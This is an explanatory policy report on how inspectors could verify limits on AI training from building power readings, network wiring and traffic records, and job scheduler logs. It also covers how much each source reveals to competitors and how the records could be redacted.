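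The closest example for weights is BarraCUDA, an attack that recovered them from two of Nvidia's small Jetson boards using electromagnetic probes. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of threats to self-driving cars, describes this attack and another called DeepTheft, which read a CPU's energy counter about 1,000 times a second. DeepTheft identified network structure and hyperparameters with a reported accuracy above 99 percent but did not recover weights.

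A building's power meter produces too little data to reveal the weights of a large model. At 20 readings a second and 12 bits per reading, it records about 78 megabytes a month. At that rate, recording the two terabytes of a model with a trillion weights would take more than 2,000 years, even if every bit described a weight. However, the limit doesn't protect smaller facts about the model, such as the number of layers, which fits in a single byte.

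The limit also doesn't apply when readings come from every chip. Nine readings a second from 100,000 chips, at one byte each, add up to about 2.3 terabytes a month. The main protection then is that the readings seem to depend much more on the kind of operation than on the numbers being processed, as Maia and colleagues found for the magnetic signal. This pattern isn't guaranteed to hold. Kalyanapu and colleagues cite earlier attacks that extracted secrets from CPUs because power use varied with the data.

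### The rhythm of a training run

Training has its own side channel, which at a large site can be visible in the whole building's power draw. In each training step, the chips compute corrections to the weights, exchange them, and wait for the exchange to finish before starting the next step.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, includes power recordings from a large training job on racks of H100s. Power climbs close to the chips' maximum while they compute and can fall almost to the idle level while they exchange data. Each cycle takes from less than a second to tens of seconds, depending on the job. In the recorded job, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second.

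*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the difference between an H100's full and idle power draw at 667 watts, including power supply losses, so 100,000 chips working in step could make a site's demand rise and fall by 66.7 megawatts.

The time from one peak to the next is the length of a training step. A competitor who also knows the number of chips can put that length into the usual formula for training operations:

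weights × tokens per step ≈ chips × useful operations per second per chip × step length ÷ 6

If 30,000 chips each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and a step takes ten seconds, the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens per step is 2 × 10¹⁹. The model could have a trillion weights and process 20 million tokens per step, or have two trillion weights and process 10 million. An inspector with a good guess at either number could estimate the other. The estimate would be rough because it depends on how efficiently the chips work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, note that the length of a step also varies with the network and with how the developer divides the work among chips.

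The low-power part of each training step shows how long the chips wait for data from one another, which indicates how good the developer's engineering is. Less frequent dips may show when the developer saves a checkpoint. A competitor who knew how fast the storage was could roughly estimate the model's size from the length of such a dip. A long drop at an irregular time could mean that the run crashed.

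### Slower readings

Inspectors could protect the step length by averaging the power over longer periods. Averaging reduces a regular swing to this fraction of its true size:

|sin(π × f × τ) ÷ (π × f × τ)|

Here f is the number of steps per second and τ is the averaging time in seconds. The effect depends heavily on how long each step takes.

| Averaging time | Swing that remains with 1.1-second steps | Swing that remains with 10-second steps |
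|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 second | 11% | 98% |
| 1 minute | Almost none | Almost none |

Kimpson and colleagues tested how much a power meter can average its readings before training becomes hard to detect. Their software searches five minutes of a building's power readings for a single, slowly drifting rhythm. On simulated data, it found nearly all undisguised training runs when the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. Disguising a run lowers the accuracy, and other equipment with a similar cycle can cause false alarms. Anyone with readings this detailed can also work out how long each training step takes.

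If each reading were an average, Rahman and Tajdari's rate of one reading a second would hide most of the rhythm in a run with one-second steps, but almost none in a run with ten-second steps. Instantaneous readings at the same rate would be even less safe, because a run with 0.9 steps per second would appear to have a ten-second rhythm, and someone who knows the sampling rate could calculate which step lengths would produce that pattern.

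One-minute averages of power draw still give inspectors the total energy used, from which they can estimate the number of operations. But averaging removes the rises and falls in power within each minute, which makes it much harder to tell whether those operations were training.

### Totals for many chips

Adding up the power of many chips hides what small customers are doing much better than it hides a large training run. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) explains that the swings of N independent jobs partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of N, while swings that happen at the same time add up in full. If 10,000 servers each vary by a kilowatt, the building's power varies by roughly 100 kilowatts when the servers vary independently, and by 10 megawatts when they are all working on one training run.

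This suits an inspector who is looking for very large runs and isn't interested in individual customers. Smaller runs can disappear among the other work, and the inspector can't tell which chips took part in a run. Several medium-sized runs also partly hide one another. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) reports that starting a group of training jobs at random times, instead of nearly together, reduced the site's largest power swing from 4.7 to 3.5 megawatts.

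Operators also have a practical reason to flatten the rhythm, because swings of tens of megawatts can damage generators and destabilize the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that fills the low-power pauses with extra work, and Nvidia's GB200 chips can hold their power above a set minimum. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90 percent of full power, energy use rose by 10.5 percent. Smoothing would help keep the step length secret, but it would also hide the rhythm from inspectors and lead them to overestimate the size of the run, since some of the energy would do no useful work. The parties would need to declare any smoothing and agree on how to correct for it.

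### Noise, delay and verdicts on site

A meter could add random noise to the numbers it reports. Suppose the chips at a site draw an average of 100 megawatts, or 72 gigawatt-hours over a 30-day month. Noise of 5 percent would shift that total by 3.6 gigawatt-hours, which is about 7 × 10²⁴ operations if 10²⁶ operations take 49 gigawatt-hours. An inspector could accept this uncertainty when checking a limit of 10²⁶ operations, but hardly when checking a limit of 10²⁵.

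Adding noise does little to protect frequent readings, because anyone with enough readings can average it out. If the noise in each reading is independent, lining up the readings from 10,000 training steps and averaging them makes the noise 100 times smaller. A run with ten-second steps completes that many in about 28 hours.

Delaying the release of readings doesn't make them less accurate. An operator could release its readings three months late and give inspectors a hash commitment on the day of each measurement, so that nobody could change the readings in the meantime without detection. A developer could then release a new model before competitors saw evidence of its training. But an inspector would see the first signs of a prohibited 100-day run only when it was nearly over. Delay would also do little to protect the model's architecture, which might stay valuable for longer than three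 months.

A sealed device next to the meter could instead analyze fast readings on site and release only a verdict. The method of Kimpson and colleagues would suit this well because it reduces 6,000 readings (five minutes at 20 a second) to one score and compares it with a threshold. The step length would stay inside the device. Inspectors could not investigate a doubtful result or apply better software later unless the device kept its readings under joint seal. Both sides would also have to trust the device, as with nuclear information barriers, although a power meter and a short program should be much easier to check than equipment that examines a warhead.

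A verdict every five minutes would show when each run started and stopped, while a weekly one would reveal much less. If a site is allowed to train below a ceiling, inspectors would need an estimate of the training's size as well as a verdict that it took place.

### A monthly total or nine readings a second

If inspectors collected nine readings per second from every chip at a site with 100,000 chips, they would have about 2.3 trillion readings after a 30-day month. At the other extreme, they could collect one energy total for the whole building for the month. If that total lies between 0 and 72 gigawatt-hours and the meter rounds it to the nearest 0.1, it has 721 possible values and contains less than ten bits of information.

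| Fact about the site | One energy total per building per month | Nine readings per chip per second |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of computing | Rough estimate | Better estimate |
| Training or inference | Not shown | Usually shown |
| Start and end of a run | The month, at best | Within seconds |
| Which chips worked together | Not shown | Often shown, because their readings rise and fall together |
| Length of a training step | Not shown | Shown if steps last more than about two seconds |
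| Number of layers | Not shown | Possibly shown, although the experiments used faster readings |
| Training data and weights | Not shown | Not shown in any of these experiments |

The monthly total is the better choice for checking a ceiling on training if the site's energy use stays well below what a prohibited run would need. A competitor who saw the total jump from 20 to 60 gigawatt-hours would still learn that the developer had started something large or gained many customers.

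For a ban on training, a building's total power draw reveals too little, and readings from every chip reveal far more than the inspector needs. A fast power meter on the building, with a sealed device that releases a weekly verdict, would be a better compromise. It would keep the length of training steps and most customer activity private, but it would miss small training runs and any run whose power swings the operator had smoothed out to protect the grid. Kimpson and colleagues have tested their detector only on simulated power data, so someone would first have to test it at a real data center.

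## What cluster topology and network traffic show

A large training run needs many chips that keep exchanging data. Inspectors could therefore check compliance with a ban on training by examining the network, without seeing the computation.

Chips exchange data fastest over the links inside a server and more slowly over the network between servers. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian et al., 2025) reports that each chip at Alibaba's cloud business generally has its own card for this network, running at 200 or 400 gigabits per second. The site's outside connection carries users' questions and the answers to them, and is much slower per chip.

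Scher and Thiergart used Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in 2024, to calculate how much bandwidth training and inference need. Meta trained it on pods of 128 chips, each pod holding a complete copy of the model. After every training step, a pod sends out its corrections to the weights and receives the average of all the pods' corrections. At two bytes per weight, that is 810 gigabytes in each direction. A step takes about 6.2 seconds, so each pod needs 131 gigabytes per second each way.

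A pod running inference needs to exchange only text with the outside. If its 128 chips read 40,000 tokens per second, the text is about 85 kilobytes per second. Training therefore needs roughly 1.5 million times as much bandwidth between pods. The inference figure is an extrapolation from 16 chips, because there is little public data on large inference clusters. Inference that spreads one model over several pods would need much more bandwidth between them.

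### Reading a wiring diagram

With a complete wiring diagram, an inspector could work out the largest group of chips able to train one model together. The inspector would start by treating the chips inside each server as a group, then add up the bandwidth of the links between groups and merge any groups that could exchange data fast enough for training. The inspector would repeat this until no more groups could be merged, then take the largest.

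The inspector has to follow indirect paths too. In the wiring that Liu and colleagues describe, the first chip in each server connects to one switch, the second chip to another, and so on. Data for a chip on a different switch first moves between chips inside the server, then crosses the network, so two chips can train together even if they don't share a switch.

The size of the largest group of interconnected chips limits the size of a training run. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, a pod of 128 chips would need about 62 years to perform the 10²⁶ FLOP that 29,000 chips could do in 100 days.

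A diagram can rule out large-model training at a site, but it can't confirm that such training is happening. Chips with fast links can also run inference, and an operator may want the freedom to switch between that and training. With slow links between pods, a site could still do small training runs. In 100 days, one pod could perform about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train a small language model or adapt a larger one.

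### How developers divide a training run

Developers usually combine several ways of dividing the work among chips, and each leaves a different pattern of traffic.

| Method | How it divides the work | Traffic pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Several copies of the model train on different examples | A large burst at the end of each step, between chips that hold the same part of the model |
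| Tensor parallelism | Several chips share each matrix multiplication | Heavy traffic throughout the step, usually inside one server, where the switches can't record it |
| Pipeline parallelism | Each chip or group of chips handles a few consecutive layers and passes the results on | Smaller messages of equal size between neighboring stages, with each stage starting a little later |
| Expert parallelism | Different chips hold different subnetworks of a mixture-of-experts model | Repeated exchanges among all the chips that hold experts, as tokens travel to them and back |

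These patterns remain visible even if nobody reads the data itself. A record of which chips exchanged data, how much, and when may be enough to work out how the developer arranged the run.

### Reconstructing a customer's training run

Cloud companies already reconstruct such arrangements to find faults, because a slow link can hold up an entire training run and customers often don't tell them how the work is divided. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei's cloud business that has run on a commercial-scale training platform since October 2024. The system uses flow records from the switches, which list the sender, receiver, start time, duration and size of each transfer.

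The software first groups chips that exchange data, because chips working on different jobs don't need to communicate. It can't detect transfers inside a server, so it uses a map of the site to merge groups that occupy exactly the same servers. It found 19 training jobs in one minute of records from a cluster of 2,880 chips, and the researchers confirmed the result with the customers.

Next, the software examines each pair of chips that communicate. Long gaps between transfers mark the boundaries between training steps. If the transfers within a step are all the same size, the software labels the pair as pipeline parallelism, and otherwise as data parallelism. It then corrects some errors by applying the rule that if chips A and B are a data-parallel pair, and B and C are too, all three belong to the same data-parallel group. Jiang and colleagues tested this on five jobs with 1,024 chips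 each. From one minute of records, the software labeled 96 percent of the pairs correctly without the rule and 100 percent with it.

The end of each burst of corrections also shows when a training step finished. For another job with 1,024 chips, the software's timeline differed from the job's own logs by no more than 0.3 percent.

Alibaba's system, used in a cloud with more than 40,000 chips, needs even less information, only how much data each network card carries per second. Cards that serve the same part of the model in different copies carry traffic in bursts with the same rhythm, so the software groups them by rhythm. If 512 cards form 64 groups of eight, the job has eight copies of the model, each on 64 chips. Small delays between the groups' bursts show the order of the pipeline stages.

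Liu and colleagues don't report how often these layouts were correct, but they report that the system found 99.3 percent of network failures and that 98.2 percent of its alarms were genuine. For a job with 2,048 network cards, it used the layout to test about 4 percent as many connections as a full check would. It would probably have missed more failures if the layouts had often been wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that unusual jobs and new kinds of parallelism can cause the system to make errors.

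Both teams needed accurate layouts to repair networks and weren't trying to prove that traffic leaks secrets, so their results are stronger evidence of leakage than a laboratory attack on a short list of models. They didn't test their methods on customers who disguise their traffic.

Besides the layout, a competitor could learn the model's size and the number of tokens it processes per training step. If each copy of a model sends 810 gigabytes of corrections per step at two bytes per weight, the model has about 405 billion weights, or half that if the exchange method sends everything twice. The competitor could then use the usual formula for training operations to calculate the tokens per step, which can't be worked out from the rhythm of the power draw without the number of weights. For Llama 3.1, 16,384 chips and a step of 6.2 seconds give about 17 million tokens, close to the actual 16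 million. The match is weak evidence of accuracy because the step length is an estimate, but the calculation needs very few numbers.

To check a ceiling on training, an inspector needs only the total number of operations. Flow records would also reveal the model's size, the developer's engineering choices, and every slowdown and crash.

Traffic on the outside connection can expose information about what a model's users are doing. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper might infer the topic of an encrypted conversation with a language model from the size and timing of the data packets. It evaluated 28 models and found the weakness across major providers. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) examines whether encrypted traffic also reveals which model someone is using and what task a team of AI agents is working on. An inspector with detailed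 records of this traffic could try the same methods.

### How secret the wiring is

Companies have already published a lot about their clusters. Liu and colleagues give the number and speed of Alibaba's network cards and how they connect to switches. In *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), Nvidia explains how its network equipment spreads traffic evenly over parallel links. The program of ACM SIGCOMM (2025), a networking conference, includes a design for large AI clusters with optical switching, by researchers at Peking University, the Chinese AI company StepFun and elsewhere. Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 for outsiders to calculate the traffic between its pods.

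These publications make it hard to argue that the general wiring of an AI cluster is a valuable secret. But a company chooses what to publish and when, and it often publishes after it has released the model. The wiring of its newest cluster, the links between its sites and the layout of a current training run may still be secret. A saboteur could also use a full diagram to find the switches whose failure would disable the most chips.

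Inspectors could study the diagram on site, with part numbers covered, and leave it there. Flow records need much stricter protection because they show how the operator's customers use the network.

### Declaring a bandwidth limit

An operator could declare the maximum bandwidth between groups of chips instead of handing over a diagram. Scher and Thiergart suggest an illustrative limit of one megabit per second in each direction for their pods of 128 chips. The inspector would learn the pods' size and bandwidth limit, but not their internal wiring.

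At that speed, a single exchange of 810 gigabytes would take 75 days. Pipeline parallelism would also be far too slow. If each token requires sending 5,000 16-bit numbers from one pod to the next, the link can carry 12.5 tokens per second, whereas Meta's training run processed about 2.6 million per second.

An honest operator would have the same trouble loading a model into a pod, so Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Cameras and inspections would check the switch's position. Images and video would also be slow to transfer. A two-megabyte image would take 16 seconds to leave the pod, so operators might have to limit most pods to text and accept closer monitoring of the others.

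The right limit also depends on training methods, which are changing. In one method, DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing the accumulated changes. Sharing every 100 steps cuts the traffic by a factor of 100. Compressing the changes might cut it by another factor of 100. Scher and Thiergart multiply the two reductions, although the evidence for them comes from separate experiments, some on much smaller models. Training would then need about 13 megabytes per second per pod, only about 150 times as much as text inference.

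A limit of one megabit per second would still make such a run about 100 times slower. If researchers reduced the traffic by another factor of 100, the limit would no longer slow training much, and lowering it would start to obstruct inference.

Developers have good reasons to adopt these methods even without a treaty. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a version in which groups of chips don't wait for one another. A central program merges the updates from whichever groups are ready, as long as there are enough of them. The resulting models performed about as well as those from standard training. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, the cluster did useful work 80 percent of the time with eight groups, compared with 40 percent when all the chips ran as a single group. This kind of training would also produce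 less of the synchronized traffic that the fault-finding systems look for.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) simulates training on a trillion tokens with eight groups and links of 200 megabits per second, a speed that many home internet connections reach. The simulated run took about 16 weeks, compared with 29 for the original DiLoCo. A treaty limit of a few hundred megabits per second could therefore be too high, at least for some models.

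Limiting a whole building's outside connection wouldn't work even with today's training methods. A site with 100,000 chips has about 780 pods, which together could need 66 megabytes per second to serve text. Scher and Thiergart estimate that two buildings training one model together might need only 13 megabytes per second. Any limit high enough to serve text would also allow the training, so the limit has to apply to each pod.

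### Checking for missing links

Inspectors could also confirm that no fast links connect the pods. The operator would cover the equipment inside a pod and let inspectors examine every cable that leaves it. The inspectors would learn almost nothing about the pod's internal design and wouldn't have to interpret any traffic.

Inspectors could check a random sample of pods, because a large training run would need many of them. If 100 of the 780 pods had forbidden links, inspectors who examined 22 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Hidden connections would make the check less reliable. As with a chip count, seals or cameras would have to monitor the pods between visits.

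This proves that the site can't run a large training job across its pods by conventional methods. Some operators would find this restriction unacceptable because they couldn't use the same chips for training later. Scher and Thiergart point out that an owner could restore the fast links fairly easily. That would be convenient if the parties later agreed to allow large runs, but it would also let a country leave the agreement quickly.

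### Counting traffic without recording flows

An operator that wants to keep its fast links could install meters that count the data leaving each pod and report one total per day. Outgoing data is a better measure than incoming data, because loading a model brings hundreds of gigabytes into a pod even if the pod only runs inference.

By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a pod that writes text around the clock sends out about 1.5 gigabytes a day. The same pod would send about 11 million gigabytes a day in conventional training of a model like Llama 3.1, and about 1,100 in training that cut this traffic by a factor of 10,000. A daily limit of 50 gigabytes would separate text inference from both kinds of training. The operator would have to declare other large transfers, such as video or inference that spreads one model over several pods.

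A daily traffic total, like a monthly energy total, hides the details of a run. It still gives a competitor a rough idea of the amount of training, because the total grows with the number of weights and the number of exchanges. A meter that reported only whether the pod stayed below the limit would reveal less.

Where the network spreads traffic evenly, inspectors might be able to measure a few links and estimate the rest. But they shouldn't treat uneven traffic as a sign of cheating, because Nvidia's engineers usually trace it to faulty hardware or software.

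Low traffic totals can help verify a ban on large training runs at an inference site. But neither traffic totals nor computing totals can show that only approved models are running. That would take evidence tied to the data itself, such as the hashes that network taps would record under the proposal in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

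## Job scheduling records and customer workloads

Job scheduling records show what a site's chips did more directly than power meters and traffic counters, which give inspectors only an estimate. Operators use them for billing and fault-finding. Inspectors could use them to account for a site's chip time, but a single entry may also reveal a customer, an employee and a training method.

The entry below is invented, but several of its fields match those in the logs that *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes from two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory.

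| Field | Entry | Use to an inspector | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job number | 4417203 | A gap in the numbers may point to a missing entry | How many jobs ran between two entries |
| Customer | halden-bio | Adding up one customer's chip time | Who the customer is |
| User | r.santos | None | An employee's name |
| Job name | moe-1t-256k-context-try7 | A hint of the job's purpose | Type and size of the model, the training stage, six earlier attempts |
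| Submitted | 3 March, 21:10 | None | The job waited five hours, so the cluster was busy |
| Start and end | 4 March, 02:10, to 9 March, 02:10 | The job lasted 120 hours | When the customer was training |
| Chips | 4,096 | Chip time, together with the duration | Scale of the project |
| Servers | Pod 3, servers 1–512 | Comparison with the chip count | Where the customer's model was |
| Final status | Canceled | None | The customer stopped early |
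| Starting point | Checkpoint from job 4398110 | Linking jobs that trained the same model | The order of the developer's experiments |
| Work directory | /halden/clinical-notes/stage4 | None | The kind of training data |

An inspector needs only the start time, end time and number of chips to calculate that this job took 491,520 chip-hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, that is about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. If the rules cap the compute used to train any one model, the inspector also needs to know which saved model, if any, the job started from, to add up all the jobs that trained the same model. Schedulers don't normally record this, so the parties would have to add a field for it.

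The operator could delete the user, submission time and work directory from the records without affecting the calculation. Deleting the job name would remove a useful clue, since the Shanghai researchers used names to help sort jobs into types such as training and evaluation. But a user can give a job any name, so names are weak evidence when the two sides are rivals.

Jobs use chip time whether or not they finish, so an inspector who counted only completed jobs could miss most of the computing. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) analyzes the logs of an 800-chip Japanese cluster while a single project used it to develop medical language models. Canceled jobs took 73.5 percent of the chip time. The developers had set a generous maximum length for each training job and stopped it once the model no longer improved.

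A scheduler entry shows that a job held the chips, but not how busy they were. On the Japanese cluster, average chip utilization was 23 percent in the median one-server job and 98 percent for jobs on 17 to 32 servers. The calculation from chip-hours is therefore much more accurate for large training jobs than for small ones.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

The inspected party controls the scheduler, so inspectors have to compare its records with something harder to change. They can start with the number of chips they counted at the site:

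chips × hours = chip-hours in jobs + idle chip-hours + chip-hours under repair + unexplained chip-hours

Suppose a site has 20,000 chips, which gives 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The log lists 12.6 million for jobs, 1.2 million for idle chips and 0.5 million for repairs. That leaves 0.1 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the ceiling were 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors could ignore this gap.

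Inspectors would still need evidence that the chips reported as idle were really idle. For this, they could also compare the log with power meters, as Baker and colleagues propose. At the power levels that Vercellino and colleagues measured for an H100, 1.2 million chip-hours would use about 88 megawatt-hours if the chips were idle and 835 at full load. The difference is only about 8.5 percent of what the site's declared jobs would use at full load. Inspectors who had only the building's total would need to know the average power of those jobs quite accurately to notice it.

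Meters on individual servers would make this easier. To protect customers, the operator could release readings only for the hours when the log lists a server as idle. Inspectors would see a flat line near the idle level and learn nothing about customers' jobs. The share of idle chips can be considerable, as at the Shanghai laboratory, where it was about 30 percent.

The operator could also send inspectors a hash commitment for each day's log. Inspectors would pick a server and a past moment at random and ask for the matching entry. If the log lists two jobs on the same whole chip at that moment, or has no entry for that moment, the operator would have to explain why.

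A ceiling on training is also hard to check from job records because one training run may appear as dozens or hundreds of entries. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a run on about 16,000 chips that was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Developers also stop runs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training job on 1,000 chips that consisted of 28 runs within ten days, partly because of faults and partly because engineers kept changing the code.

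After a restart, a job goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats whatever it had done since. The repeated work uses chip time without adding to the model's training, so an inspector who adds up the chip-hours will overestimate the size of the run, especially if the developer rarely saves checkpoints. A developer close to the ceiling might want the repeated work subtracted, but it would have to show inspectors when each checkpoint was saved and which steps the job repeated.

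### What published logs have revealed

The Shanghai logs, from March to August 2023, are old for this field but unusually detailed. On the newer of the two clusters, which had 2,416 chips, evaluation made up 92.9 percent of the jobs and used 0.8 percent of the chip time. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, made up 3.2 percent of the jobs and used 94.0 percent of the chip time. The median job on each cluster lasted two minutes.

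The Japanese cluster had a similar pattern in early 2025. About 77 percent of its jobs ran on a single server and together used 1.8 percent of the chip time, while the 3.3 percent of jobs that ran on 17 or more servers used 73.3 percent.

This pattern helps both inspectors and the sites they inspect. If inspectors at the Shanghai cluster had examined only jobs with at least 256 chips, they would have covered more than 96 percent of the chip time and left nearly all the entries closed. But the right cutoff depends on the site. At the Japanese cluster, examining only jobs on 17 or more servers would have missed more than a quarter of the chip time. Deliberate deception would also make any fixed cutoff less reliable.

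The logs also reveal how developers work. In Shanghai, developers regularly tested unfinished models, typically by submitting many small evaluation jobs at once. A competitor could use these bursts to tell when a new checkpoint was ready. If a rule required tests before deployment, inspectors could use the jobs' timestamps as evidence that some tests came first, although a scheduler entry can't show which model the developer tested or whether it passed.

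Records of failed jobs can also reveal information that a cloud company is unlikely to want its customers or competitors to have. About 40 percent of the Shanghai jobs failed, mostly early on and because of simple errors in code or settings. Faults in chips, networks and storage caused 11 percent of the failures but accounted for more than 82 percent of the chip time used by failed jobs. The researchers also linked some faults to overheating while the cluster trained models with seven billion weights, and the laboratory improved its cooling.

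ByteDance's records cover 778,135 training jobs over three months and include 9,582 manual restarts, mainly to change code or test new settings. Wan and colleagues also describe a typical pretraining run, which moves from small trials to general text, then to specialized data and finally to longer inputs. The developer gradually adds chips as the inputs get longer. Someone who saw only the dates and the number of chips might recognize the final stage and guess that the model was nearly finished.

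The Japanese logs support this concern. Konishi and colleagues plotted the number of jobs that started each day, grouped by size. Jobs on 17 to 32 servers were common from mid-January to early March, and jobs on 3 to 16 servers became more frequent from mid-February. The researchers thought this change probably marked the start of fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a trained model to particular tasks. Knowing what the project was doing made the pattern easier for them to interpret, but a well-informed competitor might reach the same conclusion.

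Each operator published this information months or years after the jobs ran, when it was less sensitive than current records would be. None of these clusters belonged to a leading American developer, so the information also reveals less about the newest models.

### How harmless facts combine

Records that reveal little separately can expose a secret when someone combines them. Suppose a competitor obtains two facts about a new model. The scheduler shows that its training occupied 16,000 chips for 69 days, and a storage record shows a saved model of 810 gigabytes. These numbers are invented, although they resemble those of Llama 3.1. The competitor can then make three calculations:

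1. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16,000 chips perform about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 69 days.
2. At two bytes per weight, a file of 810 gigabytes holds 405 billion weights.
3. Training takes about six operations per weight and token, so the number of tokens is 3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹), or about 15.6 trillion.

The competitor can now estimate how much training data the developer used, even though neither record includes that figure. The estimate implies a ratio of about 39 tokens per weight. Developers run expensive experiments to decide how to split their computing between a bigger model and more data, and the ratio shows how this developer divided its own.

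The calculation would be wrong if the chips performed only 3.2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, because the true number of tokens would then be 12.5 trillion. The file's size is also easy to misinterpret, because a checkpoint for resuming training contains more than the weights. In the usual method described in the Shanghai paper, the optimizer (the part of the training software that adjusts the weights) needs another 12 bytes per weight. A full checkpoint of the same model would be about 5.7 terabytes, and a competitor who assumed two bytes per weight would conclude that the model had 2.8 trillion weights.

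The simplest protection is to withhold the file size, since inspectors can check compliance with a ceiling on training without it. But they could still infer the model's size from detailed network records, so the parties have to consider everything inspectors will receive before deciding whether a record is safe to release.

### Redacting the log

The operator can replace the names of customers and users with random codes. If each customer keeps the same code, inspectors can still add up its chip time. But a stable code also makes the customer easier to identify, since one public statement about a 20,000-chip training run might be enough to match the code to a company. Changing the codes every three months would limit how much of a customer's record a match exposes, but inspectors couldn't add up the chip time of a longer run unless a trusted person or device linked the old code to the new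 one.

Reporting jobs by size class hides the exact number of chips each one uses. The invented job with 4,096 chips could appear in a class of 2,049 to 4,096. To be safe, inspectors would have to assume that every job in the class uses 4,096 chips, which could nearly double the apparent size of a job near the bottom.

Rounding the times has a similar drawback. If the operator rounds the start down and the end up to a whole day, the hypothetical job appears to last 144 hours instead of 120, an overestimate of 20 percent. The same rule would make a two-minute job appear to last 24 hours, so rounding by the day suits only long jobs.

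Together, the two methods can protect the secret in the Llama-like example. Suppose the log gives the number of chips as 8,193 to 16,384 and the duration as two to three months. Even a competitor who knows the exact file size can then only estimate that the training data was between about 7 and 21 trillion tokens. An inspector who assumes the highest values gets 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well below a ceiling of 10²⁶. The developer has shown that it complied while revealing only a wide range for the amount of training data. A run closer to the ceiling would need more exact records.

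For small jobs, the operator could report only totals. A monthly report for the site with 20,000 chips might look like this:

| Chips per job | Number of jobs | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 61,000 | 0.2 million |
| 9–256 | 5,200 | 1.3 million |
| 257–4,096 | 140 | 4.1 million |
| More than 4,096 | 6 | 7.0 million |

The chip-hours add up to 12.6 million, so inspectors can still compare the report with the chip count. Even if every job had trained the same model, the total would be only about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At that rate, the site would need more than five months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Until then, inspectors wouldn't need to know which jobs belonged together, provided the model didn't also train elsewhere. A report like this should cover at least a month, because daily totals by job size would show the same shift between stages that Konishi and colleagues found.

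Inspectors could then ask for full entries for a sample of jobs. They should make each job's chance of selection proportional to its chip time. In the newer Shanghai cluster, about 94 of 100 selections would then have been pretraining jobs, compared with about three if every job had been equally likely to be chosen. Some large jobs would be selected more than once, so inspectors would open fewer than 100 entries.

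The operator could show the selected entries on site and keep the originals. If an entry still left doubt about what a job did, someone could rerun part of that job under secure conditions.

### What a cloud company already knows

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which therefore already have some of the evidence that inspectors need. For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed six providers and examined the privacy policies of large and small ones to find out what data they collect.

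| Information | Does the provider normally have it? | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses | Yes | Who is using the chips |
| Type of hardware and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Power use and network traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the chips were probably training |
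| Chip utilization and memory traffic | At some providers | A better estimate of the computing |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Which model ran and how |

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies keep basic information about large customers and give it to a government when a law requires it. A company could also verify what a customer declares and report only suspected violations, much as banks report suspicious payments. Officials would then see far less than if every provider sent them its full records.

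Billing data alone can clear a customer whose total computing is below the ceiling. But a customer may use several providers, each of which knows only its own part. Adding up the total would require the providers to use a common code for each customer, and a common code is easier to trace back to a name than one used by a single company.

The provider may have only billing data. A customer that rents a block of servers for months can run its own scheduler on them. The provider then knows how long the customer held the servers, but only the customer can show how it divided that time among jobs. Inspectors would need access rights that cover both companies.

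Heim and colleagues wrote mainly about domestic regulation, using as their case study a 2023 American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Rival states would have less reason to trust a cloud company's reports. China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and Heim and colleagues also cite American orders that gave the US government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. An inspecting party might suspect the provider of helping its own government, and a foreign customer might suspect it of passing records to the inspectors' government.

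Many leading developers own their data centers or have close financial ties to the companies that do. Heim and colleagues warn that the developer and the data center provider could then both benefit from false reports, and they recommend outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. An independent provider's records can back up a developer's declaration, but those of the developer's own subsidiary add little unless inspectors can compare them with chip counts and meter readings.

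### Non-AI jobs

Some customers use AI chips for scientific simulations or graphics. Software can often recognize this work from hardware readings. But Heim and colleagues caution that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake leads to a report to a regulator. They suggest combining automatic classification with customer declarations, and looking further into unclear cases.

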